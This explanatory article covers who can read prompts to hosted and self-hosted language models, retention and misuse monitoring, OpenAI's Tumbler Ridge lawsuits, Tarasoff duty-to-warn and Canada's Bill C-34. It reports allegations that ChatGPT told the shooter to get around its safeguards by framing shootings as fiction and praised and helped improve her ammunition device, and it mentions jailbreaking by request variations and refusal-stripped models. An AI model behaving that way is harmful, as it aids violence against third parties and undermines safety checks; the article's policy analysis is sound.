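# Privacy and monitoring duties for self-hosted and hosted language models

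## Who can read a prompt, and what a duty to monitor means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Its parameters, or weights, are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model over a network, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model without the developer's involvement. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. A self-hoster is a person or organisation that runs an open-weight model on machines under its own control, and a host is a company or person that runs a model for other people.

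The difference matters for privacy because whoever controls the computer that runs a model can normally read, copy and keep the prompt (whatever the user sends, together with the rest of the conversation). Encryption protects the prompt as it crosses the internet, but the computer must decrypt it before the model can process it. A few hosts, such as Apple with its Private Cloud Compute, use sealed processors meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading prompts.

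Access to prompts lets a host notice when a user seems to be planning a shooting. If the user runs the model on a private laptop, no company has that chance. Lawmakers and courts are now working out what hosts must do with what they can see, and whether similar duties could apply to people who run models themselves.

### One prompt, five machines

Suppose a woman pastes a letter from her doctor into a language model and asks what it means. Who ends up with the letter depends on where the model runs.

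| Where the model runs | Who holds readable text | Who knows who she is | What goes into a log | Who might receive an order for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own laptop | She does | Nobody else | Whatever her chat program saves to disk | She, or whoever has the laptop |
| Her employer's server | The employer | The employer, through her login | Whatever the employer chooses to record | The employer |
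| A cloud machine she rents | She does, on hardware the cloud company owns | The cloud company, through her account and payments | Her own records, plus the cloud company's billing and connection data | She or the cloud company |
| A host's programming interface, through an app | The host, and usually the app's developer | The developer; the host may know only the developer | Prompts, answers and safety checks at the host, for weeks by default; whatever the app keeps | The host or the developer |
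| A consumer chatbot | The host | The host, through her account | The whole chat history, plus safety records | The host |

mySociety's *Running open LLM models* describes a typical reason for using a laptop. The charity, which builds civic websites in Britain, had survey responses from people who had used its service for writing to politicians. It asks respondents to leave out personal details, but enough of them include some that staff treat the whole dataset as personal. So a developer ran OLMo-2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on a laptop to describe groups of similar responses, and no response left the charity's own equipment. The price was a slower and weaker model that needed more detailed instructions.

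An organisation's own server works the same way as far as outsiders are concerned. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, had a model interview university students by text chat on servers that the researchers controlled. They did not want to send confidential interviews to an outside company, which would have required a formal agreement with that company under European data protection law. The researchers could read every answer, since the purpose was to collect them.

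An employee who uses her company's server is in the students' position. OpenAI and Google cannot see her doctor's letter, but her employer can, or at least whoever administers the machine can. Using a hosted service for staff would not change the employer's access much, since OpenAI lets enterprise customers pull conversation logs into their compliance software. An employer that runs its own model also takes on work that a host would otherwise do. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, lists usage monitoring, access controls, safeguards against inappropriate content and compliance with breach-notification rules among these tasks.

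A rented cloud machine is harder to classify, because the renter picks the model and decides what to log, but somebody else owns the hardware. mySociety tried this too, at about $0.80 an hour through Hugging Face, a company that distributes and runs open-weight models. It sent only public material: sentences from parliamentary debates and the Wikipedia pages they might link to. It is still exploring how to make such use fit its legal and privacy commitments. That caution seems sensible, because although a cloud company may promise by contract not to look inside a customer's machine, it knows who pays the bill, and a court can issue orders to it as well as to the renter.

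A developer's software can use a programming interface (API) to send prompts to a model that a host runs. The woman's prompt then passes through two companies. If she uses a health app built on OpenAI's API, the app's developer knows who she is, while OpenAI may know only the developer, unless the letter names her, as doctors' letters do. Both companies may hold a copy of the prompt.

A consumer chatbot keeps the user's text, account, and often payment details in one place. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic has also begun asking for identification in a small number of cases where account activity looks fraudulent or abusive.

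### How long hosts keep prompts

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it, and the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. "Temporary" chats do not appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets automatic deletion at 18 months unless the user picks another period. If the user turns off activity saving, Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours.

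Deleting a chat does not always erase it. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account. If a human reviewer has seen a Gemini conversation, Google keeps a copy, detached from the user's account, for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the usual retention period is 30 days after deletion. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If a user lets Anthropic train on her chats, it may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years.

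API prompts are usually deleted sooner. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, answers and the results of its automatic checks, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days, with the same two-year and seven-year rule for flagged material, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days. Some features store data longer so that the customer can resume an old conversation, and OpenAI keeps those records until the customer deletes them.

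Business customers can sometimes negotiate an exemption from this. Under zero data retention, the host processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for this arrangement, and its terms make the customer responsible for its users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

In June 2026 Anthropic restricted that option for its most capable models, which by November included Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days, even when a customer reaches the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and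 a check of each request alone can miss the pattern. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a version that lets them hold the monitoring records in their own cloud storage.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed another answer to the same problem. Software looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. In principle, then, a host can monitor without any employee reading the conversations. However, OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

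Governments and private litigants can demand the data a host keeps. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires American authorities to produce a subpoena, court order or warrant before it releases account details, and a warrant or its equivalent before it releases conversations. In an emergency that threatens life, OpenAI may release data without any of these. It tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. Private litigants can serve a subpoena through a court in California, although OpenAI may object if they have not first tried to get the chats from their opponent (OpenAI, 2026).

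OpenAI reported 13 government requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2024. It reported 75 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. The numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but they grew elevenfold in eighteen months.

### How a host watches for misuse

Monitoring starts with software, because no company could employ enough people to read everything. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as threats of violence. It also lists hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. The company also uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and blocklists. Complaints from users and outsiders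 supplement these tools.

When a tool flags an account, trained staff read the passage in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the alert, since people also ask about violence when writing a novel or after seeing the news. If they find a serious enough breach, they ban the account, look for the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies that test flexibly, reasoning that a user may be dangerous without stating a target, a method and a time. Google describes milder steps for API customers, which can begin with an email and end, for serious violations, with closing the account.

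The published figures show the scale of enforcement better than its accuracy. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In the same months it received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The ban total is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries. Of the 15,079 reports it made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which detects known files and does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a chat.

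Police referrals are much rarer. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is most of the credible threats on the service or a small part of them.

### What a model's publisher sees, and what still leaks

All of this monitoring depends on prompts reaching a host's servers, which doesn't happen when people run the model themselves. mySociety's developer downloaded OLMo-2 as a single file of weights and ran it in a program on a laptop. AI2, the research institute that made OLMo-2, received no prompts, had no account to ban and could not take the file back. A publisher or download site can record that somebody downloaded a copy. A model's developer can also train it to refuse certain requests before release, but cannot monitor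 whether it still refuses them on other people's machines.

Prompts can still leave a self-hosted system in several ways. The program that loads the model may send its maker telemetry, meaning automatic reports about crashes and usage. These reports don't necessarily include conversations, but the user has to check. Tools are a more obvious leak. If the model searches the web to explain the doctor's letter, its search terms may put the diagnosis in a search engine's records. OpenAI warns its API customers that data sent to outside tool servers falls under those servers' own retention policies, and the same applies to data that a model on a laptop sends to an outside tool.

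If the chat program saves a history on disk, an automatic backup may copy it to a cloud account, which gives the text to a company that can receive a court order. A thief who takes the laptop, or a police officer who seizes it with a warrant, may also get the history unless the owner has encrypted the disk. A home server left open to the internet can also give strangers access.

Users can combine self-hosted and hosted models. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) built a "gatekeeper", a small model on the user's own computer that rewrites each prompt to remove names and other identifying details before passing it to ChatGPT. It is meant to protect the user from the host, its employees and contractors, hackers, and anyone with a legal order. If it removes every such detail, none of them can tell from the text who wrote it, but they can still read the question,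 and the account that sent it may identify the user.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Hosts say that most of their monitoring enforces their own usage policies, which they can tighten or relax. Legal duties are separate from these policies, and public debate about AI companies tends to conflate four of them.

- A duty to monitor is an obligation to look for harmful use without having had any alert. An example would be a law that made every chatbot company scan all conversations for plans of violence.
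- A duty to report is an obligation to tell an authority about harmful use once one knows of it. American law requires OpenAI and other hosts to report apparent child sexual abuse material.
- A duty to preserve is an obligation to keep records that would otherwise disappear. An American agency can have a host hold a user's data for 90 days, and as Anthropic points out, such a request does not in itself require the company to disclose anything.
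- A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, which courts enforce through lawsuits for damages. A victim's family might sue a host on the ground that a sensible company would have acted on a warning sign.

A legislature can impose any of these duties without the others. A host that must report but need not monitor can comply by passing on whatever it happens to come across, so it can reduce what it has to report by looking less. A duty to preserve can stop a scheduled deletion, but it cannot bring back a prompt that nobody stored. The duty of care is the least predictable for a company, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Monitoring produces the knowledge that triggers a duty to report and the records that an authority may want to preserve, and in a lawsuit it may supply the evidence that the company knew.

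## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account and had considered telling the police, but decided not to. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government have since sued OpenAI, mainly arguing that it should have told the police. Their cases depend on the duty of care, in particular on whether a host that notices a dangerous user must act to protect the people that user might hurt.

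### From the first flag to the attack

OpenAI has confirmed that it closed the account in June 2025 for breaking its policies, and that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that the company judged the conversations to fall short of its threshold for a referral, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

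According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that in June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company's Intelligence and Investigations team then allegedly concluded that the user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but senior managers allegedly overruled the team. In complaints from September 2026, the plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose department handles public relations. They make this last claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they suspect it but do not know it first-hand.

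Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He says the investigators report to him and public relations played no part. In the replies quoted by Bond and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), he does not say whether the investigators recommended a call. Whether they did is probably more important for a negligence case, since a company that overruled its own specialists is in a weaker position than one whose specialists were unsure.

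The two sides also dispute what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested how to improve it, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can refuse 1,800 requests and still answer others it should have refused.

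On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant. The B.C. government (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

Diab notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that police had made several mental-health calls to Van Rootselaar's home and that she had been hospitalized against her will more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to get them back. This history makes it hard to say what a report from OpenAI to the police would have achieved. Officers might have taken a report about gun violence more seriously because of what they knew, or they might have treated it as another sign of a problem they were already failing to solve.

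### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In early March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to Diab, Altman promised that OpenAI would set up a direct line to the RCMP, work with privacy, mental-health and police experts on how it reviews high-risk cases, and review past cases to see whether any now called for a report. The company has since pledged to get better at spotting banned users who return, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). In the spring Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police.

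The wording of OpenAI's current referral test is close to that of the old one. OpenAI used to require an immediate risk of severe physical harm, and it now requires an imminent and credible risk of harm. The bigger change is in how flexibly staff apply the test.

All of these changes are voluntary, so OpenAI could reverse them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told Bond that the underlying problem is that only people who profit from the product examine the safety systems.

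### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March 2026. Seven families sued in California in April. Another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the September suits were filed because OpenAI had withdrawn from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

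The families argue that OpenAI was negligent because it knew of a danger and failed to take the reasonable step of calling the police. They also argue that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack because ChatGPT helped with the attack itself. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, describes it as a chatbot "helping plan murders". Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* adds product liability, which treats ChatGPT as a defective product. These differences matter for deciding who should monitor, because the negligence claim depends on what OpenAI's staff saw and did, while the other two depend largely on what the model wrote.

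British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province claims OpenAI's leaders rejected advice to contact the RCMP and that "one telephone call" could have prevented the attack. The province also accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe while failing to enforce its protections. Any money would go to the community, including towards a new school. Attorney General Niki Sharma, who announced the suit, compared it to the province's litigation against opioid manufacturers, in which the province is trying to recover its own costs.

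The lawyer Lee wrote in July, before the province filed, that it might choose that route because British Columbia's Family Compensation Act sharply limits what anyone can recover for the death of a child. A claim for the price of a school may therefore be worth more than a claim on behalf of the dead. Lee also thinks the case will be difficult. Canadian law recognises that someone who controls a source of danger may have to warn those at risk, but no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company must warn people about a threatening user, whether its failure to warn caused a shooting, or whether a Canadian court can hear a case about a decision made in California.

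OpenAI first asked the American court to send the families' cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses, medical providers and police are. It argues that a California court cannot compel most of them to testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) describes motions in which the company adds that local courts and jurors are best placed to judge questions about Canadian policing, mental-health care and gun rules. Sharma responds that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

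On 7 December OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It said it was not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an easily identifiable person.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's chats be released on 8 December, except for passages with practical guidance on explosives and other weapons. OpenAI wanted to keep the chats sealed and had earlier refused to give them to the province. As CP24 reports, Corley rejected the company's argument based on British Columbia's privacy law because nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That finding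 could matter in other disputes over chat logs. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

OpenAI's comparison with a psychotherapist refers to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. Under American common law, people usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, even if they could easily give a warning. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and *Tarasoff* applied that exception to therapists.

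Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided that he should be confined and told the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued because nobody had warned her or the family. The court held that once a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person.

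California wrote the duty into statute in 1985, and therapists there now fulfil it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four that do neither.

Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, argues that courts could extend this reasoning to AI companies. In her view, the duty comes from having special knowledge of the danger someone poses and a particular responsibility for that person, and an AI company can have both. The law can require therapists to warn even though they must break a strong professional promise of confidentiality to do so. ChatGPT's users have much weaker legal protection, so she thinks privacy is a weaker objection to imposing the duty on an AI company.

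A negligence claim would also let courts avoid some difficult questions about whether software is a product and what makes it defective. Courts could instead ask what the company's staff knew and whether their response was reasonable.

The comparison is weakest on the relationship. A therapist examines a patient, often over months, and has training in judging risk, while an OpenAI reviewer reads text from an account whose owner may be lying, joking or writing a novel. Lior concedes that even psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, so it is unclear how moderators could meet a similar standard. She also concedes that the harm to privacy could be greater because of scale. A therapist sees a limited number of patients, but a broad duty on AI companies could push them to monitor millions of people and report what they find to governments. In the United States, this might in some cases violate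 the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

Poddar named the woman he meant to kill, but in many violent chats the user names no one. Later courts have disagreed about how much this matters. Some ask only whether harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link to a particular person. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege a threat to "real people", and the chats may show whether Van Rootselaar identified any of them. If she did not, OpenAI could still have called the police, but it could not have warned a victim, as therapists are expected to do under California's statute.

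The facts of *Tarasoff* also support the "one telephone call" theory less than the case's fame suggests. Poddar's doctors called the police, who questioned and released him, but nobody warned Tarasoff. A plaintiff who relies on the case must therefore still show that a report to the RCMP would have led to more effective action.

Lior would address most of these difficulties by limiting the duty to conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because software flagged the content and people reviewed it. She would consider including self-harm, and cites *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father is suing over his son's suicide. According to his complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's Gemini account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. A court might require Google to suspend such an account or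 alert an emergency contact, although adult users would first have to name one.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects to this kind of litigation altogether. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), he argues that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear, that the lawsuits amount to regulating speech, and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to those who need them. His objection is stronger against claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against the claim that OpenAI failed to contact the police.

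### The Florida State University suit

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a woman is now suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the attack.

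In both the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. It can easily claim ignorance only in Florida, because in the Tumbler Ridge cases it has admitted that it found the account, closed it and considered a referral. Its best defence there is that the law did not require it to do more.

Together, the two defences give a company a reason to monitor less, as does a duty to report without a duty to monitor. Lior expects judges to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence now that the danger is well documented. That may deter a company from switching off its monitoring entirely, but a court would find it harder to fault a company that only set its software to flag less.

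### Why most flags are wrong

How much a company should flag depends partly on arithmetic. The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of users, which is close to the "more than one billion" that Kwon gave in a statement quoted by MobileSyrup.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and one in a million is planning violence, which makes 1,000 people. A classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 of the planners and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 999,999,000 users, or about a million harmless people. The share of flags that are right is therefore

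990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%, or about one in 1,011.

The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, but most of its alarms are false because of the base-rate problem. Harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

A company can improve the result by having people check the flags. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real planners flagged and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless users flagged. The company can also raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the clearest cases. Suppose the classifier then catches 70% of planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000.

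| What the company does | Planners referred to police | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every flag to the police | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Reviews every flag first | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% | 109 |
| Raises the threshold, without review | 700 | about 10,000 | 7% | 300 |
| Raises the threshold and reviews | 630 | about 100 | 86% | 370 |

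Using both methods cuts the number of harmless people referred from a million to about a hundred, but misses 360 more planners. The higher threshold also reduces the number of flags to check from a million to 10,700. At ten minutes a flag, that cuts the staff needed from about 93 full-time employees a year to one.

These figures probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy. The harmless users who trigger a classifier are the ones whose chats look most like real threats, so reviewers may wrongly refer far more than 1% of them to the police. If reviewers referred 10% of these users at the original threshold, the police would receive about 100,000 mistaken referrals, and fewer than one in a hundred of all referrals would be correct.

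The example is a strong argument against a law requiring companies to report every automated flag, but it is much less relevant to Tumbler Ridge. If the plaintiffs are right, the classifier had already flagged Van Rootselaar, and trained reviewers had judged the threat credible. At that stage, the chance that a user is dangerous is far higher than one in a thousand.

### Would a duty to report flood the police?

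Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, thinks a legal duty to report would push companies back towards the top of that table. A company that risks a penalty for staying silent but not for reporting a harmless user will report when in doubt. The police, who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, would have to sort through the reports. And people who use chatbots to think through difficult emotions might stop if they believed doing so could lead to a police visit.

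Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material on their systems. Diab does not think these duties are a good model for AI companies. A professional assessing a threat considers the person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, while an AI company usually has only fragments of text from which to predict what someone will do.

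One proposed compromise is an independent body of threat-assessment specialists that would receive companies' reports and decide which to pass on. Canada's financial intelligence agency plays this role for banks. Diab grants that such a body could reduce over-reporting and make the decisions more accountable. But companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to find cases to report, and the body's staff would still be judging text without knowing the person who wrote it. He prefers voluntary agreements like the one between OpenAI and the Canadian government, with companies drawing on more police and mental-health expertise when they set their rules.

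Diab's own account of the case contains the best reply to him. He says the police knew about the hospital stays and the guns, while OpenAI knew only about the chats. A report would have given the police both sets of information. A company that lacks context has good reason not to decide alone that someone is dangerous, but it also has reason to pass a serious case to somebody who has the context.

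This reply works only if referrals are few. Police can manage to check the records of a few hundred people a year, but checking a million would mean searching the records of many innocent people. That favours limiting the duty to cases that trained staff have reviewed and judged credible, much as Lior suggests. Companies might respond by reviewing fewer cases, so the duty would probably need a minimum standard for review.

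Lee would rather British Columbia pass a reporting law than spend years litigating an untested duty, since the province controls its own legislation and could act within a single session. A federal measure, Bill C-34, is already before Parliament. A statute could also set the reporting threshold in advance, whereas a court would set it knowing that the user went on to kill.

### If she had run the model herself

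If Van Rootselaar had used an open-weight model on her own computer, no company's software would have flagged her in June 2025, and no investigators would have read her chats or debated whether to call the RCMP. Nobody could have banned her either, though the ban achieved little because she opened another account.

If she had used a self-hosted model, the only safeguard left would have been the refusals its developer had trained into it. The model might still have declined many of her requests and urged her to get help. But she could have looked for a version with the refusals removed, or kept using an older version, since no update would have reached her unless she installed it. OpenAI says that she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safe answers.

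If the shooter had used a self-hosted model, the police and the hospital would still have had the same information about her. Investigators who searched her computer after the attack might have found no readable chats, and no company would have had a copy on its servers for a judge to unseal.

The families might still have tried to sue the model's developer over what the model wrote, as they are suing OpenAI for aiding and abetting. They could not have sued anyone for staying silent, because no company would have known there was anything to report.

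## Canada's Bill C-34 and chatbots offered to the public

On 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Most of the bill concerns social media, including a plan to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but one part sets rules for AI chatbots. Those rules would apply to operators of large public chatbots, so someone who runs a model at home for her own use would have no duties under them. The rules also would not require a company in OpenAI's position to call the police.

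Bill C-34 is not yet law. MPs debated it in late October, and it is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. According to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026), as of 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The House and the Senate must then approve the bill, and cabinet will choose when each part takes effect.

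A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would enforce the rules. During the October debate, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited a government estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). If the estimate is right, enforcement is unlikely before 2028.

### Which chatbots count

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a "chatbot service" as an AI system that meets five conditions:

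- It communicates over the internet.
- It is available on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada.
- It converses in ordinary language and gives adaptive, human-like responses.
- People can use it, over several exchanges, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.
- Its developer or operator has not fully scripted its responses in advance.

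The condition about relationships seems aimed at companion apps, but a chatbot meets it merely by being able to simulate a relationship. ChatGPT can play a friend or a therapist, even if most people use it for something else, and so can almost any modern language model. So in practice, coverage depends mostly on whether the system works over the internet and is open to the public. Cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a particular purpose.

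Most of the duties apply only to a "regulated" chatbot service. Under section 7, a service becomes regulated if its number of users reaches a threshold that cabinet will set later. Cabinet can also designate a smaller service if it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

| System | Works over the internet | Open to the public in Canada | Regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on a laptop, for the owner's use | No | No | No |
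| A company's internal assistant | Usually | No, staff only | No |
| A hobbyist's public chat server | Yes | Yes | Only if cabinet designates it or it becomes very popular |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly, because of its number of users |

A model run on a laptop is outside the bill's definition because it does not communicate over the internet, although one could argue that it is available through a publicly accessible application, since anyone in Canada can download a chat program and a model to go with it. If the owner lets the model search the web, this reason for excluding it is weaker, but she would then be operating a service with one user, which is below any plausible threshold.

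The bill does not cover an internal assistant that only staff can access. It is less clear whether the bill covers business accounts that an employer buys from OpenAI, because the definition has no separate rule for the business version of a public chatbot.

The hobbyist's server meets the definition, but she would not have to follow the rules on crises or safety plans unless the server became regulated. Her one duty, under section 9, would be to tell the Commission how many users she has if it asks. The maximum penalty for ignoring the request, even for an individual, is $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. The actual penalty would presumably be far smaller, since the Commission must consider a person's ability to pay.

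The power to designate small services is sensible in principle, because a little-known server that offers a model with its refusals removed may be more dangerous than ChatGPT. But cabinet has to designate services one at a time, so somebody must first notice the server, and its owner can move or rename it faster than cabinet can write a regulation.

If a developer builds an app on another company's model, such as a popular health app on OpenAI's API, the developer is the most natural "operator" because it runs the service that the public uses. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed points out that a small operator can usually change the interface, the instructions and the filters, but can't retrain the model. The bill would still hold it responsible for what the model writes.

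### What operators must do

Several duties concern the chatbot's own output. Section 49 requires operators to take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, including incitement to violence and material that encourages children to harm themselves. Section 53 covers harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human or a doctor, manipulating users into emotional attachment, or encouraging suicide or serious violence.

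Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment, and let the user talk to a human.

An operator could probably comply with section 51 in a suicide case by showing the number of a crisis line that is open. The appropriate service for a person who is planning a murder is less clear, and the bill does not specify one. Hannaford (2026), in a critique for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, asks whether it might be the RCMP. Section 51 only requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, and a user who intends to kill someone can ignore the suggestion.

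Operators must also submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish most of it. Under section 58, the plan must describe any criteria and processes the operator uses to decide whether to tell the police that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. It must also include the number of times the operator told the police, the agencies it told and the circumstances. The public version must omit the circumstances, to protect investigations.

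These disclosures would improve on OpenAI's current practice of publishing a number of referrals with no baseline. But section 58 does not require a company to count the cases in which its staff considered a referral and decided against it, as OpenAI's staff did with Van Rootselaar. The Commission could add this count to the plan by regulation.

### Telling the police remains optional

Under section 17, the Commission must consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, then issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to pass on and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower threshold than OpenAI's test of an imminent and credible risk, because it requires neither imminence nor much certainty.

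An operator that ignored the guidelines would not break the law, because the penalties apply to breaches of the act, its regulations and the Commission's orders. The bill therefore contains no general duty to report. However, the minister must begin a review within three years of the relevant section taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

Guidelines could still matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a company acted reasonably might treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. Plaintiffs in a future case like Tumbler Ridge could then cite a published standard, which the present plaintiffs cannot do.

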